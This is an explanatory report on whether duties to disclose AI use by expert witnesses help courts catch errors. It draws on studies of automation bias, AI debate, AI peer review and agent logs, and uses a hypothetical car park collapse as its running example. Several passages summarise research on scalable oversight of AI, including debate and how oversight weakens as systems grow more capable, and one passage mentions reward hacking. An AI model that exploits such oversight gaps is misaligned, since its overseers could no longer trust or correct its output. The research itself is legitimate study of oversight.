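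The licensing effect applies only loosely to AI, because a conflict of interest gives the adviser a reason to mislead, whereas using AI is a way of working. With AI, licensing would more likely take the form of carelessness. An engineer who writes "I used AI to summarise the maintenance file" might feel less need to read the file because she has warned everyone. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. Requiring her to state how she checked the summary should reduce the risk.

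The problem of discounting carries over better, because a judge who learns that the engineer used AI doesn't know which parts of her work to discount, or by how much. He might trust her site inspection less, though it involved no AI, and still believe her statement that nothing in the file suggests extra weight. Unlike the people guessing at coins, he usually hears from an opposing expert, who can correct him if that expert knows where to look.

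### Does it pay to own up?

A purely self-interested expert will disclose AI use if D < q × C, where D is the cost of disclosing it, q is the chance that someone will discover it if she hides it, and C is the cost if they do. The amounts below are invented and stand for lost fees and future work.

| Situation | D | q | C | q × C | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £2,000 | 5% | £30,000 | £1,500 | Conceal |
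| Opponents routinely ask for logs | £2,000 | 20% | £30,000 | £6,000 | Disclose |
| They ask, but stigma is worse | £8,000 | 20% | £30,000 | £6,000 | Conceal |
| Starting point, with less stigma | £1,000 | 5% | £30,000 | £1,500 | Disclose |
| Severe stigma and heavier penalties | £8,000 | 20% | £60,000 | £12,000 | Disclose |

With the initial figures, she should disclose if the chance of discovery is above 6.7% (£2,000 ÷ £30,000). Quadrupling the stigma raises that threshold to 27%. A court that wants more declarations can therefore increase detection, punish concealment or avoid penalising people who disclose. The last option would probably take the fewest resources.

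An expert can also avoid AI altogether. If using AI saves her £5,000 of work, the third row shows a loss of £3,000 if she discloses it and £1,000 if she conceals it, so she does better without AI. Some judges might welcome that, but it would be a pity if she gave up a search tool that worked.

The known court cases suggest that the chance of discovery, q, also depends on whether the AI made a mistake. Suppose q is 30% when the output is wrong and 2% when it is right. An expert who is sure her output is right then expects concealment to cost £600 and disclosure to cost £2,000, so she keeps quiet, whether or not her confidence is justified. Fear of getting caught therefore has the least effect on overconfident experts, whose confidence an opponent most needs to test.

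There is some evidence from outside the laboratory that people are penalised for disclosing AI use. University of Economics – Varna's *The Hidden Cost of Disclosure* summarises a study of undergraduates in which those who disclosed AI use were more likely to face accusations than those who hid it. The students who disclosed may also have used AI more heavily, so this doesn't prove that disclosure caused the accusations. Matsubara describes authors' fear that editors will give a polished manuscript a lower score if it comes with a declaration, and this fear raises D even if it is mistaken.

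The calculation leaves out conscience, which matters a great deal to most professionals. Many experts will disclose their AI use because a rule tells them to, and would be offended by the table. The calculation matters most for experts who are unsure whether the rule covers what they did, because a vague rule lets them keep quiet without feeling dishonest.

### If everyone has to declare

Making every expert declare AI use would offset the stigma of disclosure only if both sides comply. Suppose both car park engineers used AI and a juror gives 20% less credit to anyone who admits it. If only the owner's engineer admits it, she looks worse than her rival for no good reason. If both do, neither gains an advantage. A compulsory rule with weak detection could therefore leave the honest engineer at the same disadvantage as before.

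Making disclosure compulsory did not remove the penalty for AI use in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. But those experiments took place when disclosure was still unusual, and couldn't reproduce a profession in which everyone had been disclosing for years. Their later work gives some support to the idea that the penalty might shrink in such a profession. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* found that people who learn of AI use see the work as less typical, then the worker as less committed, and finally the result as less authentic. If the process starts with AI seeming unusual, making it ordinary should weaken the later judgments.

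Declaring AI use probably won't remove readers' doubt about authenticity, and for experts it shouldn't, because a court is relying on the engineer's own reasoning. A good declaration would let readers limit that doubt to the parts where AI affected the reasoning.

A declaration that everyone makes can also lose its stigma because it becomes meaningless. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authors did not explain the repetition. According to the statement, a model had polished the language and had no part in the research. This may have been true of some papers, but readers could not tell which.

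Specific questions would be harder to answer with a template. Every expert could state whether AI selected documents, produced figures, drafted opinions or suggested changes to the conclusions, and add a sentence of detail for each yes. Because everyone would fill in the same form, answering it would carry little stigma. An expert who hid her use of AI to search the file could no longer say she forgot to mention it, because she would have had to write "no" above her signature. The penalty for a false answer would be much heavier than for an omission, which would raise C without putting honest experts at any greater disadvantage.

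## Do disclosure duties help people oversee AI-produced analysis?

Disclosure duties probably help most when the reader already has an expert, the time to check and a reason to find faults. Elsewhere, a declaration may change very little. Oversight here means that people can find and correct errors in analysis they did not produce. No study seems to have measured whether readers correct more errors when experts have to disclose AI use, so the evidence has to come from tracing the steps between disclosure and correction, and from experiments on how well people check AI.

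### From disclosure to correction

The car park engineer's search missed the resurfacing contract. For disclosure to correct this, the builder has to learn that AI did the search, and then get the prompts, the results and the owner's documents. Someone on his side needs the skill, time and motive to check them. The findings then have to change the outcome, either because the engineer corrects her opinion or because the judge stops believing it.

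Some invented numbers show how much the builder can lose along the way. Say he has a 50% chance of learning about the search, then a 50% chance of getting usable records, a 30% chance of finding the contract with their help, and an 80% chance of changing the result. Multiplied together, these come to 6%. A declaration that every expert obeys raises the first figure to 100% and the total to 12%. If she also has to hand over the records, the total is 24%, and nearly all the remaining failures happen at the checking stage. (The builder might not need any of this. If nobody has cleared the site, his engineer could find the asphalt in the rubble.)

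| Duty | What it provides | Where the chain usually breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Bare declaration (Federal Court of Canada) | Knowledge that AI created some content | The opponent has no records |
| Declaration of the task (Ireland) | An idea of where to look | The opponent has to ask for the prompts and may not get them |
| Prompts attached to the report (New South Wales) | Records of AI drafting, though perhaps not of AI searches | The opponent may not be able to afford an expert to check them |
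| Discovery (US federal courts) | Prompts and other records | The opponent may not suspect AI use, and the log may not exist |
| Notice to the client (RICS) | Knowledge before the work starts | The client may lack the skill to check, and outsiders learn nothing |
| Private audit file | Detailed records for a skilled inspector | Inspectors see few audits, and see them late |
| Preserved AI draft (California police reports) | The AI's original wording | The defence has to obtain it, perhaps before a quick guilty plea |

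Debt cases show that a court can have all the records and still miss many errors when nobody has much motive to check them. If a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can win by default, without an opponent reading the papers. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases that creditors had won this way in Los Angeles. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced it, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have had to correct first. The court had about 55 pages of documents per case, but its attorneys had roughly four minutes to review each case. The audit didn't cover contested cases or AI-written evidence, so it can't show how many errors an opponent would have caught.

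### What the duties add

One benefit of a disclosure duty is that an engineer who knows she will later have to describe her search has a reason to save her prompts as she works. If she has to disclose only whether she used AI, she has much less reason to save anything. In the Connecticut case, the expert's team kept no complete log, and there is still none after a year of argument.

Disclosure can also affect which parts of a report get checked most closely. Suppose the builder can pay for 40 hours of an engineer's time, and the owner's report contains ten pieces of analysis. Four hours on each would not be enough to test a search of 40,000 documents. If the builder's engineer knows that AI did the search, he can spend 25 hours on it. But if the real mistake is in the joint strength calculation that the owner's engineer did himself, the declaration will have drawn attention away from it.

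Disclosure duties also keep a named person answerable for the AI's work, which may improve her checking before the opponent sees anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. But an engineer is answerable for a report she signs even if she never mentions AI, so the declaration mainly helps the opponent know what to ask her.

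### Duplication, emptiness and box-ticking

Critics can argue that disclosure duties duplicate experts' existing duties to be accurate and independent and to give their reasons, so experts shouldn't have to sign a further statement. Legal Futures reported that the Civil Justice Council's working group considered this possible duplication during its consultation.

The best reply is that disclosure gives people a reason to check for omissions. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes errors that are present in AI output, such as an invented citation, from omissions, such as a material fact left out. Nothing in the output points to a missing fact, so the only way to find it is to redo the work. The engineer's duty of accuracy covers the missing contract, but it doesn't help the builder if he has no reason to think a contract is missing. Knowing that AI chose the documents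 gives the builder a reason to repeat the search.

A second worry is that declarations will become uninformative once AI is in every word processor, search engine and structural program, because every expert will truthfully say yes. The reply is that experts should describe their work instead of the technology, including how they chose the documents, where each input came from, and who or what wrote the first draft. These details are useful whether the expert used AI, a keyword search or a graduate student, and nobody has to define AI. This seems right, but it implies that rules written around the phrase "use of AI" will become less useful over time.

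Declarations may also replace checking. Williams studied the AI rules and guidance for New York's courts and found that institutions without evidence of how often AI tools fail tend to rely on training, checklists and certificates of review. A certificate can show that a review took place without showing that it was effective. In Williams's example, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written rules required staff to check AI output independently. An expert could similarly sign "I have verified all AI output" after little checking.

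A disclosure rule can make it harder for experts to sign a declaration without checking the AI's work by requiring them to state what they compared with what, and what they found. For example, it is hard to write "I read 1,000 of the rejected documents and eight were relevant" honestly without reading the documents. Signing a declaration could plausibly lead experts to check less carefully, but no experiment seems to have tested this.

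### How well do professionals catch AI errors?

Even a skilled reader with the right records may miss an error in AI-produced analysis. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the physicians whose recommendations had no planted errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

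The physicians given flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they got about 62% of the cases with flawed advice right (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). They resisted many of the errors, but far from all. The model is old, but that matters little here because the researchers chose the errors.

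Experience seems to protect people only partly from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies that found a strong effect used online workers with no stake in the answer. A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment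 and notes by doctors who didn't, so the doctors probably weren't just copying it. But this doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

An expert who expects cross-examination has a strong incentive to check the AI's work, so she probably does better than an online worker. But wrong advice still misled the radiologists and the Pakistani physicians, who were also experts in their own fields.

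How well people check AI output also depends on what they are shown. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the facts in AI-written sentences with ten forms of AI help. Seeing the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. Seeing only the search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people with this evidence judged the rest, accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The evidence stopped helping as the checkers gained practice.

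Worledge and colleagues gave law students an AI assistant that linked each recommendation to passages in the court file. The 66 students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster with its help. This suggests that, under a disclosure rule, the builder needs the source documents more than the model's account of its reasons, which may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Opposing experts may also catch fewer of an AI's errors when they can see its answers and reasons. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked panels of three people 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Without help, the panels correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model had got wrong. When they could see three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, they correctly answered 20.6% of them. Their overall accuracy barely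 changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, so it did not reveal the loss on the questions where people were most needed. The comparison was observational, so the help may not have caused the drop.

If seeing AI answers does have this effect, the builder's engineer should calculate the load on the deck before he reads the owner's report. Otherwise, he may start from a list of inputs that omits asphalt and check only whether the numbers on it are right.

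### Does an opponent make a difference?

Most of these experiments gave people one source of advice. In a lawsuit, the other side can hire someone to argue the opposite, and recent experiments suggest that hearing both sides helps. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement on an unfamiliar scientific subject, such as mirror life, then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which might be wrong, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

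The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the subject, which helps explain the low starting figure. But guessing would have scored 50%, so even after the debate people were not far above chance. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%. A trial gives a judge far more time and information than a debate with three short turns per side, though the evidence is also much harder to assess.

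*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had similar results with claims about COVID-19. Debate improved people's judgments more than a single AI adviser did, and the benefit was largest for those who already held mainstream beliefs. If the same is true in court, an opposing expert will help a judge less when the judge's first impression is wrong.

Researchers proposed AI debate in 2018, and early experiments had mixed results. As Carro and colleagues recount, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text, but later debates did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) cites a more recent finding that debate between models not trained for it helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The builder's engineer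 probably meets that condition on questions about concrete, but without the owner's documents he may not meet it on questions about what the owner did to the deck.

AI can also review technical work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 research papers. On a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. No human reviewer raised about a quarter of the points that AI reviewers did. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, and they lost track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files.

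A large trial of AI reviews at the AAAI conference, reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), had similar results. Respondents valued the AI's ability to catch technical mistakes that humans had overlooked, but complained that its wordy reviews made extra work. These results are useful for a builder without much money, who could give the engineer's report to a model and receive 40 objections in a few minutes. He would still need someone to notice that "the report does not consider later resurfacing" matters and that the other 39 objections don't.

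### When the analysis is beyond the expert

In the examples so far, the engineer could have done the AI's work herself, given enough time. Suppose instead that she gives a model the drawings, the concrete tests and ten years of sensor readings. The model produces an argument that frost weakened one joint, which then shifted too much weight onto the neighbouring joints. She finds the argument convincing, but she could not have produced it and can't follow all of it. Can she honestly adopt its conclusion as her opinion?

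Experts in English courts sign a statement that their report gives their true and complete professional opinion. An expert who agrees with an AI's answer that she can't assess is hardly giving a professional opinion, even if she sincerely believes the answer, as a patient believes a good doctor. Whether she can adopt it should depend on what she can check.

Confirming an answer is often easier than finding it. If an AI model identifies a joint as the possible cause of a structural failure, an engineer may be able to calculate the joint's strength by hand and examine the broken concrete for frost damage. If those checks support the model's answer, she can honestly adopt it as her opinion, though she should say where the idea came from. If she can't check the analysis but the model has a good record on similar problems, she can report that record and explain how far it applies. She is then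 mostly giving evidence about the model, and someone who has tested it may be a better witness. If she can neither check the analysis nor point to a good record, she should call the result a lead that she could not confirm.

Engineers already rely on software and laboratory tests that they can't fully reproduce, but they usually know from long use, published tests or industry standards where these methods fail. Few people know as much about how a new AI model performs when analysing collapsed car parks.

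Experts may also be slow to recognise that they can no longer check an AI's analysis. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. Engineers who are less able to check an analysis may therefore be more inclined to sign it. Outside help also has limits. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four kinds of oversight in which debate did best, but all four worked less well as the system being overseen became more capable.

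Insisting on the expert's own view could also make the evidence worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises trials in which doctors working with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. An engineer who overrules a better model to prove her independence may replace a right answer with a wrong one. When she disagrees with the model, she should report both answers and her reasons so that the judge can question her about the difference.

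### Proofs and damages estimates

Mathematicians can avoid this problem by using proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. A proof checker, which is a relatively small program, tests every step against fixed rules. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof and however many failed attempts came first. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they can do that without seeing the prompts.

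A proof checker can rarely verify an expert opinion, because expert opinions depend on facts about the world. It could confirm, for example, that 62.1 tonnes is more than the 58 a joint can carry, but not that there was asphalt on the deck.

Damages are even harder to check. Suppose the owner claims five years of lost profit, starting at £400,000 a year. An AI model picks comparable car parks and predicts growth of 10% a year, which makes the claim £2.44 million. Another reasonable set gives 2%, or £2.08 million. A checker could confirm both calculations, but nobody can observe what the owner would have earned if the deck had stayed up.

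The history of the analysis therefore matters, unlike that of a proof. If the model tried 40 sets of car parks and reported the one with the highest growth, the final figure is much less persuasive, even if every number behind it is accurate. Only a log or an independent analysis would reveal this.

Errors in the code are a further risk. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 on estimating causal effects from data, which is similar to the work behind many damages claims. Codex repeatedly implemented a standard weighting method incorrectly. The standard deviation of error scores was 0.029 for human teams and in the billions for Codex. Codex 5.2 is no longer a leading model, and an expert would probably notice an answer that was wrong by billions. But a smaller mistake that turned £2.08 million into £2.44 million would look like an ordinary result.

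### Logs that nobody has read

Newer agents can work on a problem for days, and their logs can be too long to review. An agent that takes 20,000 steps and records 300 words for each produces a log of six million words. At 250 words a minute, the builder's engineer would need 400 hours to read it. Handing over the log would satisfy a rule that requires full records, but he might not find anything useful in it in time.

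The owner's engineer probably hasn't read the log of the AI's work. She may have seen only a final report and a few summaries. An opponent who uses AI to search the log could arrive at her deposition knowing more about her analysis than she does, which would embarrass her but improve oversight.

His search can fail in the same ways as hers. It may miss the important step, and Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers can lose track across many files. If he uses a similar model, it may also repeat her model's mistakes. In the same study, points raised by one AI reviewer matched another's 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. Shi and colleagues found that two AI models' mistakes overlapped more with each other than with people's. If the owner's agent ignored the resurfacing contract because it looked like routine maintenance, the builder's agent may ignore it for the same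 reason. He should use a different model and have a person read a random sample of the log.

An index of the agent's log would help both sides. The software running the agent can automatically list every file opened, every input changed and every calculation discarded, without relying on the model's own explanation. If 150 of the 20,000 steps changed an input, an engineer could read all 150 in a morning. The full log should still be available in case a dispute depends on something the index omits.

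### What else could courts do?

Courts have other ways to expose errors, and most address a different part of the chain.

| Measure | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rerun | Can reveal errors that the report gives no sign of | Costs nearly as much as the original work, and may repeat its mistakes |
| Court-appointed expert | Provides skill without loyalty to one side | May leave nobody equipped to challenge that expert |
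| Validation standard | Shows in advance how often a tool fails at a task | Can't show whether it failed this time |
| Compulsory log retention | Preserves evidence cheaply | Does nothing unless somebody looks |

Independent reruns work best when both sides have the same material. In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council asked whether parties should be able to rely on public machine translation of foreign-language witness statements if they name the tool and let others check the result with it. This is sensible for a translation, since anyone who knows both languages can also compare the two texts. For the car park, running the same tool on the same incomplete file could repeat the mistake. An engineer who starts from the site and the full collection is much more likely to find the asphalt, whether or not the owner's engineer mentions AI.

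Court-appointed experts help when the two sides have unequal resources. English judges can order a single joint expert, whom both sides instruct, and American federal judges can appoint their own, though they rarely do. A neutral expert could also examine confidential material that the builder may not see. But if that expert relies on a bad AI search, there may be no opposing engineer to catch the mistake. A joint expert should therefore disclose more about their use of AI than a party's own expert, and early enough for both sides to ask questions.

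Validation standards would spare each expert from having to test AI tools independently. New York guidance currently tells even legal aid groups to establish their own error rates, which is a poor use of their money. Williams calls for shared error rates for particular tasks, public test sets, and software that lets people run the same tests on their own confidential documents. Someone would have to repeat the tests as models change. Shared tests suit document searches and summaries, where people can establish the right answers, but they would do little to check an analysis of what caused an unusual collapse.

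Log retention is probably the easiest measure to adopt. According to Williams, New York's court system already keeps its judges' and staff's prompts as institutional records subject to audit and disclosure. A rule could require experts to save their AI logs from the day they accept instructions, and let a judge decide later who may see them. That would preserve the evidence while protecting confidential material. It would also have avoided much of the Connecticut dispute.

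In a large case, the best oversight probably combines saved logs, access to the underlying documents, and an opposing expert who does the important parts of the analysis before reading the other side's version. A homeowner arguing over a £15,000 garden wall cannot afford that. In a case that small, the most oversight the parties can afford may be a joint expert who explains her use of AI in a page and checks a small sample of what it rejected.
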